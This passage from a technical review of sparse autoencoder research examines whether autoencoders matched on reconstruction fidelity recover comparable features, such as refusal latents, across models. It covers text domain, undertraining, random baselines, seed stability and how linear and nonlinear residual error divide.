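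Michaud and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They ranked Gemma Scope latents by how often they activate, found that frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took $\alpha$ to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these figures would make $\alpha$ negative. The model assumes that both exponents are positive, so a negative $\alpha$ falls outside it and doesn't support the harmful case. They also acknowledge that the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features, so neither reading settles whether real autoencoders are in the harmful regime, and they leave that question open.

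### Broader text

The text an autoencoder is trained on can affect how hard it is to reach a given fidelity, even when the subject model stays the same. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using only medical questions and answers. Compared with Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained on broad text, the medical autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 tested and recovered more of the loss.

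Narrow text probably helps because it contains fewer kinds of features, so the same number of latents can cover them in more detail. Consistent with this, some of the medical autoencoder's latents responded to infectious mononucleosis or to hair cells in the ear. Gemma Scope latents active on medical text included ones for the word "often" and forms of the verb "get".

The size of the gain may not carry over to other domains. The collection combines six sources in a uniform format, and one set of exam questions supplies over 90% of the examples, so the text is unusually repetitive. The autoencoders also trained on 49 million of its roughly 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text for testing. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it poses a problem for matched comparisons. If one model's autoencoder trained on chat transcripts and the other's on web pages, the chat autoencoder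 could reach the target on chat text with fewer latents and still devote more of them to refusals simply because of its training text.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their results don't establish this, because an autoencoder can explain more variance than another and still miss some of those features.

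### Too little training

An undertrained autoencoder makes the model it is trained on look harder to reconstruct than it is. In the Pythia sweep, training the autoencoders for ten times as long changed which of two models had the better loss score.

Undertraining tends to affect the harder model more, because wider dictionaries take longer to train. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Their autoencoder with 16 million latents had not converged after 40 billion tokens.

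Suppose a researcher trains both autoencoders on the same number of tokens but uses a wider dictionary for the model that is harder to reconstruct. The wider dictionary is further from convergence when training ends, so its fidelity falls further below the target than it would with enough training, and the researcher widens it again. Some of the added latents compensate for too little training, but they can still raise the feature count.

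Repeating text is only a partial substitute for adding new data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* uses effective tokens, an idea from language model research that counts each repetition of a text for less than new text. Two autoencoders could therefore process the same number of tokens, but one could be less well trained if it saw more repeated text.

### Bias or information?

One view is that unequal difficulty biases a matched comparison. Suppose model B represents far more chemistry than model A but exactly the same refusal features. B's autoencoder needs a wider dictionary to reach the target fidelity, and the wider dictionary may also split the refusal features more finely. B would then have a higher count of refusal features because it represents more chemistry. Gao and colleagues similarly do not consider error a fair comparison between dictionaries of different widths, because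 a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck and so reaches a low error more easily.

The opposing view is that unequal difficulty is part of what the researcher wants to know. If model B represents more features than model A, its dictionary should be larger. Equal widths would force B's autoencoder to leave out more of the model, possibly including some refusal features. The width needed to reach a target fidelity is also a useful measurement, because it reflects how much structure the model contains.

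The disagreement is about where the extra latents go. In the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' model, where features are either on or off, every additional latent goes to a feature the dictionary had missed. B's extra latents would then represent chemistry, and its refusal count would stay the same. In real dictionaries, though, much of any extra width seems to go into dividing old concepts, since the evidence from Matryoshka autoencoders suggested that only a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represent new ones.

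The bias is therefore the greater concern when counting safety-related latents. How hard a model is to reconstruct depends on everything it represents, and safety is a small part of that. If B needs a wider autoencoder to reach equal fidelity, that is reasonable evidence that its activations are more complex, provided that both autoencoders have converged on the same kind of text. It is weak evidence that B has more refusal features, even if the refusal count rises with the width.

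## Does equal fidelity mean equal coverage of features?

Two autoencoders can explain the same share of the variance but recover very different numbers of features, because fidelity weights each feature by how often and how strongly it is active, while a count weights all features equally. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well using latents that match few of the model's features.

### Rare features

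Suppose feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, with an average squared size of $a_i^2$ when active. If features are rare and independent of each other, each adds about $p_i a_i^2$ to the total variance $V$. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the autoencoder recovers the feature and 0 if it doesn't. For an autoencoder that reconstructs the recovered features perfectly and the others not at all,

$$\text{FVE} \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i a_i^2\, r_i}{\sum_i p_i a_i^2}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i$$

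where $M$ is the number of features in the subject model.

A feature that is active on one token in a million, with a squared size of $V$ when active, adds about one millionth of the variance. An autoencoder could miss a thousand such features and lose only 0.1 percentage points of variance explained, too little to affect any practical match. The assumed size is also larger than is likely. If 50 features of similar size are active on each token, each has a squared size of about $V/50$, and missing all thousand lowers variance explained by only 0.002 points. Matching on loss has the same weakness, because ΔCE is also an average over tokens.

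Many safety-related features, such as one for a particular nerve agent, may be this rare in ordinary text. Chris Olah of Anthropic has used the term "dark matter" for features too rare for autoencoders to have extracted. A feature's frequency depends on the text as well as the model. Refusals, for example, are far more common in chat transcripts than on web pages. Some researchers train specialised autoencoders for rare safety concepts.

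### Recovery of known features

Since a real model's features are unknown, researchers measure recovery on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

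The comparison included TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

In the more realistic of two experiments, the most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Missing the rest had little effect on the variance explained because the features' frequencies varied so widely. The rarer half of the features, 1,600 in all, account for about 0.7% of the variance, while the most frequent 9% account for nearly 60%.

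Autoencoders can also miss features that aren't rare. In the other experiment, every feature was equally frequent, yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none of the features while still explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With so many latents in so few dimensions, an autoencoder can approximate an activation by combining directions that match none of the true feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active latents makes this harder.

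Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on a larger artificial dataset from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and many are arranged in hierarchies, so that a specific feature can be active only when a broader one is. The table gives the results. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

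| Design | Variance explained, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Variance explained, $k = 100$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

TopK with $k = 20$, BatchTopK with $k = 100$ and JumpReLU with $k = 100$ all explain about 89% of the variance, so a researcher would accept them as matched. Their recovery scores are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.50, respectively, although the underlying features are identical.

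Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an even sharper conflict between reconstruction and feature recovery. In their runs, Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which repeatedly pick the latent that best fits what is still unexplained, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed poorly but had the best recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, however, Matryoshka had the worst recovery, so the ranking of designs probably depends on training settings and on how researchers score recovery.

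Even with the same autoencoder design, the data can also change how fidelity relates to feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more strongly correlated, variance explained rose, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. They attribute this to autoencoders mixing correlated features into one latent. An autoencoder trained on a subject model with more correlated features might therefore reach a fidelity target while representing fewer of them separately.

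### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder performs on real models when part of it stays random. They trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, along with versions that had a fixed random encoder, a fixed random decoder, or a decoder whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

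| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection measures how accurately a classifier using a single latent identifies something such as a profession or a sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Language-model-written descriptions of latents also predicted activations about as well for the version with a decoder close to its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

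Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these scores is enough to show that an autoencoder has learned a model's features. They calculate that a random dictionary of this size has less than a 1 in $10^{315}$ chance of containing a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature. They therefore think the constrained decoder must succeed by combining nearly random directions.

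That baseline is only partly random. Its latents must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but a latent can do this and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so latents can learn a lot within this constraint. The fixed versions are stricter tests, and they explained much less variance. The fixed decoder's good score for concept detection is unsurprising, since detection depends on when latents activate, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was still trained.

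The experiments show that an autoencoder can reach fairly high fidelity with latents that match features only loosely. After only 5% of training, an ordinary JumpReLU run explained 80% of the variance, although most latents still pointed close to their random starting directions. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

### Untrained models

A language model acquires most of its features in training, so a model with random weights should have few. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on a copy with randomised weights, using 32,768 latents with 32 active. The autoencoders explained an average of 75% of the variance for the trained model and 71% for the randomised one, and the ranges across autoencoders overlapped. They describe this as similar to a result that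 Heap and others reported in 2025.

One likely reason is that the randomised copy kept its trained embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The residual stream carries that vector through the random layers. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an autoencoder with 32,768 latents could reconstruct much of the activation just by recognising common tokens. Lan and colleagues, summarising Heap and others, report that latents from randomised models tend to respond to single tokens. A latent for the word "sorry" could appear in both models, and a loose test for refusal latents would count it in both.

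Matching on loss recovered might not expose the problem either. Lan and colleagues reported cross-entropy scores, apparently loss recovered, of 0.78 to 0.94 for the trained model and 1 for the randomised one. A model with random weights already predicts text so badly that splicing in the autoencoder's reconstructions can hardly make its predictions worse.

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that latents reflect anything the model learned. Autoencoders may still find something real in trained models, because two sets of activations can be equally easy to reconstruct for different reasons. The autoencoders were also trained on only 100 million tokens, which Lan and colleagues suspect was too few to capture features well. Longer training might widen the gap between the two models.

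### Different random seeds

A count also depends on the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders differing only in their seed shared about 30% of their latents.

Other studies have found much more overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

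The disagreement probably comes partly from different definitions of "shared." *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs latents one to one and requires both their encoder and decoder directions to match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed their results, so the encoder requirement may matter more than the one-to-one requirement.

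Massive activations can also reduce the overlap. Delisle and Tan compared the top 50 latents across seeds in Pythia-1.4B. At layer 12, where the first principal component (PC1) held over 90% of the variance, only 8% of these latents were shared. The share rose to 92% with bypass, which removes PC1 before training. At the last layer, where PC1 held 11% of the variance, 96% were shared without bypass. Low overlap therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks well-defined features.

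Autoencoders with equal fidelity can differ in stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, a TopK autoencoder with 80 active latents and a JumpReLU one with about 93 both explained 90.2% of the variance in the same layer, but 12% of the TopK latents were unstable, compared with 4% of the JumpReLU latents. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the variance TopK explained from 86.2% to 90.2% but reduced its share of stable latents from 62% to 50%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

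These unstable latents contribute little to fidelity. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them barely changed variance explained or loss, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Many responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Counting latents, however, gives unstable ones the same weight as stable ones.

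The unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same subspace, which suggests that the runs divide the same region differently. Two runs might therefore have different refusal latents but a similar number of them.

Suppose 30 refusal latents appear in every run, and another 100 candidates each have an independent 10% chance of appearing. The number of refusal latents per run would average 40, with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4, so a gap of up to about eight latents between two models could easily come from different random seeds alone. The spread would be larger if candidates tended to appear together, as they might when a feature splits. None of these studies measured this spread for safety-related latents.

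Stability also separates trained models from untrained ones better than some other scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatic interpretability scores could stay high.

### How much fidelity still tells a researcher

For one subject model, with the autoencoder design and the text fixed, higher fidelity usually goes with better feature recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' results on SynthSAEBench, raising $k$ from 20 to 100 improved both fidelity and recovery for all four designs. In their tests on real models, variance explained was the best of three measures at distinguishing fully trained autoencoders from partly random baselines. The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, while concept detection separated the two in 21 and causal editing in 20.

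Studies of ordinary autoencoders provide similar evidence. Chanin tracked four autoencoders throughout training on Gemma-2-2B and found that squared error separated them more clearly than any other measure. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of many runs, and variance explained returned almost to normal after brief training. Dictionaries built from the least reproducible latents did much worse.

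This is reason enough to control for fidelity. If one autoencoder explains 60% of a model's variance and another of the same design explains 85%, the second has very probably recovered more features. A small difference is much weaker evidence of this. Squared error distinguishes autoencoders well partly because it is precise, but Chanin points out that a precise metric can still measure the wrong thing.

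The improvement with $k$ also has a limit. On the same kind of artificial data, Chanin found that latents' directions stayed close to the true features as L0 rose. But in most designs, once L0 passed a certain point, the latents became worse at activating when their features were present and staying inactive otherwise. This would affect a researcher who identifies refusal latents by the text that activates them.

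The relation between fidelity and coverage can differ between the two subject models in a matched comparison. Suppose that all features have the same size when active, and that autoencoders recover them in order from most to least common. In both models, the most common feature is active on 6% of tokens. The rarest is active on one token in 300,000 in model A and one in 1,600 in model B. In each model, the feature frequencies are spread evenly between these limits on a logarithmic scale.

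| Variance explained in both models | Features recovered in A | Features recovered in B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 26% |
| 90% | 23% | 48% |
| 99% | 46% | 85% |

If each model had 100 refusal features with the same frequency distribution as its other features, autoencoders matched at 90% fidelity would recover 23 of them in A and 48 in B. Equal fidelity would give equal coverage only if the two models had the same distribution of feature frequencies. A stricter target helps little, since the share of features that B's autoencoder recovers is 2.1 times A's at 70% fidelity and still 1.8 times A's at 99%.

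## What does the unexplained residual consist of?

The SAE residual probably contains at least three things: features the dictionary has no latent for, activity spread over too many directions for a sparse code, and errors the autoencoder itself adds. Nobody has measured these separately in a real language model. The best evidence comes from splitting the residual into the part a linear map can predict from the activation and the part it cannot. Their proportions change with width, L0, layer and training text, so two models with equal FVU can have very different residuals.

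### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for both missing features and unexplained variance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used it for features too rare for a dictionary to find. An Anthropic autoencoder had found 13 million features in the company's model Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and thought that features below some frequency might remain impossible to find.

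Olah offered this as a preliminary idea, and it assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it represents. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its name, street and business.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance, which can differ greatly from the share of features missed. Suppose missed features outnumber found ones by 100 to 1 and are equally strong when active, but are only a ten-thousandth as frequent. They would account for about 1% of the variance, so an autoencoder that explained 99% of it could still miss 99% of the features. Conversely, a model with very noisy activations could have a high FVU even if the dictionary missed no features.

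Shi and colleagues list two more quantities that have the same name. One is the share of influence that passes through error terms in a diagram of how latents affect each other and the output, which was 39% for one 18-layer model. The other is the share of prompts that the researchers could not explain to their own satisfaction using such diagrams, which was about three-quarters for Claude 3.5 Haiku. No formula converts any of these figures into another.

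### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the residual they could predict from the activation. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope, a similar public collection, for Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and kept only tokens after position 200, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. This also removed the first token, where massive activations often occur. They fitted regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

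The first regression predicts the squared length of the residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$. A weighted sum of the activation's entries accounted for 70% to 95% of its variation, with lower scores in the first and last few layers. Outside the first few layers, the full activation predicted the squared length much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did.

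The second regression predicts the residual itself, one dimension at a time, and divides it into two parts:

$$r_{\text{linear}} = Bx + b, \qquad r_{\text{nonlinear}} = r - r_{\text{linear}}$$

The matrix $B$ and vector $b$ are chosen to minimize the nonlinear part. The regression's $R^2$ (the share of variance it predicts), averaged over dimensions, ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as width or L0 rose. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but the regression did more than correct their length. If it had only lengthened them, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

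Engels and colleagues summarise the result by saying that about half of the residual is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that an average of $R^2$ over dimensions is not the share of total variance explained. For example, if $R^2$ is 90% in one dimension and 10% in another, the average is 50%, but if the first dimension has 99 times the variance of the second, the regression explains 89% of the total variance.

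The linear part of the residual may contain features the autoencoder missed. If no latent represents a feature and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, its whole contribution stays in the residual, where a linear map can predict it from the activation. Errors from the autoencoder's own nonlinear steps are harder to predict this way, but they can still be partly linear. Suppose a feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its latent outputs zero below 0.5 and reconstructs the feature exactly above it. A linear map would still predict 20% of the variance of the resulting error. The split therefore sorts errors by how well a linear map predicts them, which is only a rough guide to their cause.

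The names also don't indicate whether the model represents its features linearly. Suppose a curved feature puts a quantity $t$ in one dimension and $t^2$ in another, and the autoencoder captures only the first. The error is then $t^2$, which a linear map can copy from the second dimension of the activation, so it counts as linear error.

### The effect of width

Least squares makes the two parts uncorrelated, so their shares of the activation variance add up to the total FVU. Engels and colleagues found that, in Gemma Scope's dictionaries, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as width increased with L0 held fixed, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model. It was also roughly constant for individual tokens. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear share.

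For autoencoders at layer 20 with an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for total FVU as $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$, where $m$ is the width. At a width of 16,384, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. Holding the nonlinear part constant from there gives these estimates:

| Width | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part | Nonlinear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
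| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 62% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.065 | 0.155 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 0.185 | 0.03 | 0.155 | 84% |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary tested and depends on the same kind of fitted floor as Gao and colleagues' scaling law. The first three rows are more reliable evidence of the main trend. Widening the dictionary removes linear error but leaves nonlinear error, so the makeup of the residual changes even when the subject model stays the same.

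This pattern may not hold at every layer. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased. Gemma Scope has few autoencoders at those layers, so the size of the decrease is uncertain. The amount of nonlinear error in a model may therefore not be fixed.

Wider dictionaries also tend to have their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones, though the errors are smaller. At layer 20 of the 9B model, multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger autoencoder's squared error well.

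### Do the two parts differ?

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. The first repeats the regression on squared length for each part separately, across 329 autoencoders. The reasoning is easiest to follow for features that are either off or on at a fixed strength. Let $b_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, let $s_i$ be its strength, and let the directions $y_i$ be perpendicular. Then

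$$x = \sum_i s_i b_i\, y_i, \qquad \lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 b_i = a^\top x \quad \text{with} \quad a = \sum_i s_i\, y_i$$

The squared length is an exact linear function of $x$. For Gaussian noise centred on zero, a linear function predicts none of the variation in squared length, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same length. For real activations, a linear function predicted the squared length almost perfectly. The prediction was notably worse for nonlinear error than for linear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer features of this kind.

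A lower score could also result from variation in feature strengths. The equation is exact only if each feature has a fixed strength, so the prediction gets worse when strengths vary, even if the vector consists entirely of features. A high score does not prove that an error consists of missed features, because an autoencoder might make larger errors when many features are present, and a linear map can roughly estimate how many there are.

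In the second test, they took the error from one Gemma Scope autoencoder (layer 20, 16,384 latents) and trained one new autoencoder on its linear part and another on its nonlinear part. The first left about 54% of the variance in its part unexplained, and the second about 59%. They then had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each new autoencoder and predict, from the description alone, where each latent would activate. These predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

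Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original autoencoder. An autoencoder can also explain 41% of the variance in nonlinear error, so that error has considerable structure. Some of that structure could come from mistakes the original autoencoder makes repeatedly.

The third test added one part of the error at a time to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more. Nonlinear error therefore matters to the model's predictions about as much as linear error of the same size. It isn't harmless, but the test doesn't establish whether it carries information of its own, because an autoencoder's mistakes would also raise the loss, and adding the error back would lower it again.

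### Missed features, dense activity and introduced error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, $\text{Dense}(x)$, which no small set of directions can represent. Let $w_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and suppose the autoencoder learns the $m$ most common features imperfectly, as $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$ instead of $w_i y_i$. The residual is then

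$$r = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missed features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

One hypothesis is that the linear part of the residual consists mostly of missed features and the dense component, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of introduced error. The main evidence is the effect of dictionary width. A wider dictionary should find more features, and in the middle layers only the linear part shrinks as width increases, so the missed features should be in the linear part.

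They tested the method on data whose contents they controlled. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as real activations, passed them through the same autoencoder again, and masked some of its latents to imitate missed features. They added noise to the input to imitate the dense component and noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense component correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and the estimated introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. The correlations for the wrong pairings were only 0.10 and 0.14, so the method largely separated the two sources.

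The method's success depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations. It failed, even without added noise, on activations built from 100,000 random directions. Gaussian noise is also an easier test than real introduced error, because it is unrelated to the activation, while a real autoencoder's errors depend on the input. The hypothesis is plausible for the layers tested, but the simulation is not strong enough evidence to justify converting linear and nonlinear error directly into the three ingredients.

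### Attempts to shrink nonlinear error

Nonlinear error does not seem to come mainly from choosing the wrong latents. Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary and the number of active latents fixed but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that picks latents step by step to fit each activation. Total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and nonlinear error hardly changed.

This result weakens the view that nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error, since it excludes the most obvious source, a weak encoder. Slightly wrong latent directions are also a poor explanation, because they would cause an error proportional to the feature's strength, which a linear map can often predict. A third possibility is the limit on active latents. If a token has more features than L0 allows, the autoencoder has to drop or merge some, and which ones it drops depends on which others are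 present. This would explain why nonlinear error falls when L0 rises but not when the dictionary widens, and why a better encoder at the same L0 doesn't help.

Encoder error can be much larger in other autoencoders. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compared encoders on dictionaries of 4,096 latents for 512-dimensional activations. A similar step-by-step method, orthogonal matching pursuit, cut the length of the error by 15% to 25% compared with the trained encoder, using the same dictionary and number of active latents. If the percentage cut were the same for every activation, squared error would fall by about 28% to 44%. Two autoencoders could therefore have the same FVU even if one has a good dictionary and a poor encoder and the other has the reverse.

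Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error from information earlier in the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP layer. Reconstructions of these three components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and 6% to 10% of the total error. Therefore, at least some nonlinear error is related to signals that autoencoders capture elsewhere. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the definition of nonlinear error already includes that reconstruction.

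### Dense features

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates dense latents, which activate on more than 10% of tokens, by accident. They removed the directions of the dense latents from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not make dense latents disappear. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

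Sun and colleagues also identified functions for some of these latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some promote words beginning with a particular letter, and some affect how confident the model's predictions are. In the middle layers, others seem to track the current topic. One pair of latents distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers used such pairs to steer the model's writing, a language model judging the results usually identified the latent used when given examples from the same text. When given examples from other texts, it rated 53% to 80% of cases unclear.

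Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so a feature count can include one line in activation space twice. A latent that follows the current topic might also respond to refusals in one conversation and to something else in another, so a count that includes only latents with a fixed meaning would miss it.

These latents are part of the reconstruction, so they show that dense signals exist but not how much of the residual those signals make up. A dense latent represents one frequently active direction, whereas the dense component in Engels and colleagues' model is spread over many directions and could be noise or information in a form that sparse latents cannot capture. On their account, this component sets the gap between the floor on total FVU and the level of nonlinear error. That gap is only about 0.03 in the estimates above, a small difference between two uncertain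 numbers, so the true dense component could be several times larger or close to zero.

### Curvature

*The Geometric Wall* proposes another reason why error remains in wide dictionaries. A few active latents can span only a flat region, so if activations lie on a curved surface, the surface bends away from that region. To test this, the researchers built 150 artificial surfaces with separately chosen dimension and curvature, and trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on each. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in error at the largest width, compared with 23% for dimension alone. Dimension mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary widened.

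The evidence from real models is more limited. Only six Gemma 2 layers, three from each of two models, had enough dictionary widths to estimate a floor. Within each model, the layers with greater curvature and dimension had higher floors. Curvature and dimension rise together in these layers, so the ranking cannot separate their effects.

Error from curved features is hard to place in the three-part account. If many latents each cover a short stretch of a curve, the error changes direction from one stretch to the next, and a linear map can predict little of it. It would look like introduced error, although it comes from the shape of the model's own feature. A wider dictionary could reduce it by covering the curve with shorter stretches. This is one reason not to treat the amount of nonlinear error as a measure of how badly an autoencoder works.

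### Residuals outside Gemma Scope

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the regressions on their medical autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The total error was smaller than Gemma Scope's and harder to predict from the activation. They conclude that a dictionary trained on one kind of text can learn linear features that a general one misses. This supports the view that linear error contains missed features, because the medical autoencoders had latents available for rarer medical concepts.

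The paper on the medical autoencoders describes their remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But it measures nonlinear error as a share of activation variance, and that share was higher for the medical autoencoders. So nonlinear error seems to have grown, while linear error fell by more than that increase. The medical autoencoders' short training may be one reason. Whatever the reason, the amount of nonlinear error at this layer depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder, but barely on its width.

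Massive activations can produce a different kind of residual. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. These tokens had activation norms 10 to 100 times as large as those of any other tokens.

Delisle and Tan traced one way that an autoencoder can introduce error when it handles such activations. In each of their ten models, between 38 and 106 latents together rebuilt the first principal component (PC1). These latents also pointed partly in other directions, so their unwanted contributions in those directions had to cancel. In the four models tested, removing only the unwanted contributions of one important latent damaged the model's predictions 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole latent. Bypass removed a third of Qwen-2.5-7B's content error, so that third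 came from how the autoencoder handled PC1, either because the cancellation was imperfect or because PC1 used up latents needed for other features.

### Equal FVU, different residuals

Suppose a researcher matches two models at an FVU of 0.20. Their residuals could contain the following shares of the activation variance:

| Source of the error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed features | 0.14 | 0.04 |
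| Dense component | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Introduced error | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total FVU | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A wider dictionary would add many new features for A, perhaps including some for refusal, but few for B, where most of the extra latents would split existing features. A's count is therefore more likely than B's to be too low, even though both autoencoders explain 80% of the variance.

A researcher can create such a difference just by reaching the same target with a wider dictionary in one case and more active latents in the other. If the subject model followed the pattern in Gemma's middle layers, the narrower dictionary would have less nonlinear error because its L0 is higher. Since the total errors are equal, it would have more linear error and probably more missed features.

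Repeating the two regressions on both models would reveal a difference like this one, but equal results would not prove that the residuals match. Missed features and a dense component can both appear as linear error, so the linear error could be mostly missed features in one model and mostly a dense component in the other. Even two residuals with the same share of missed features could differ in which features were missed and how many.

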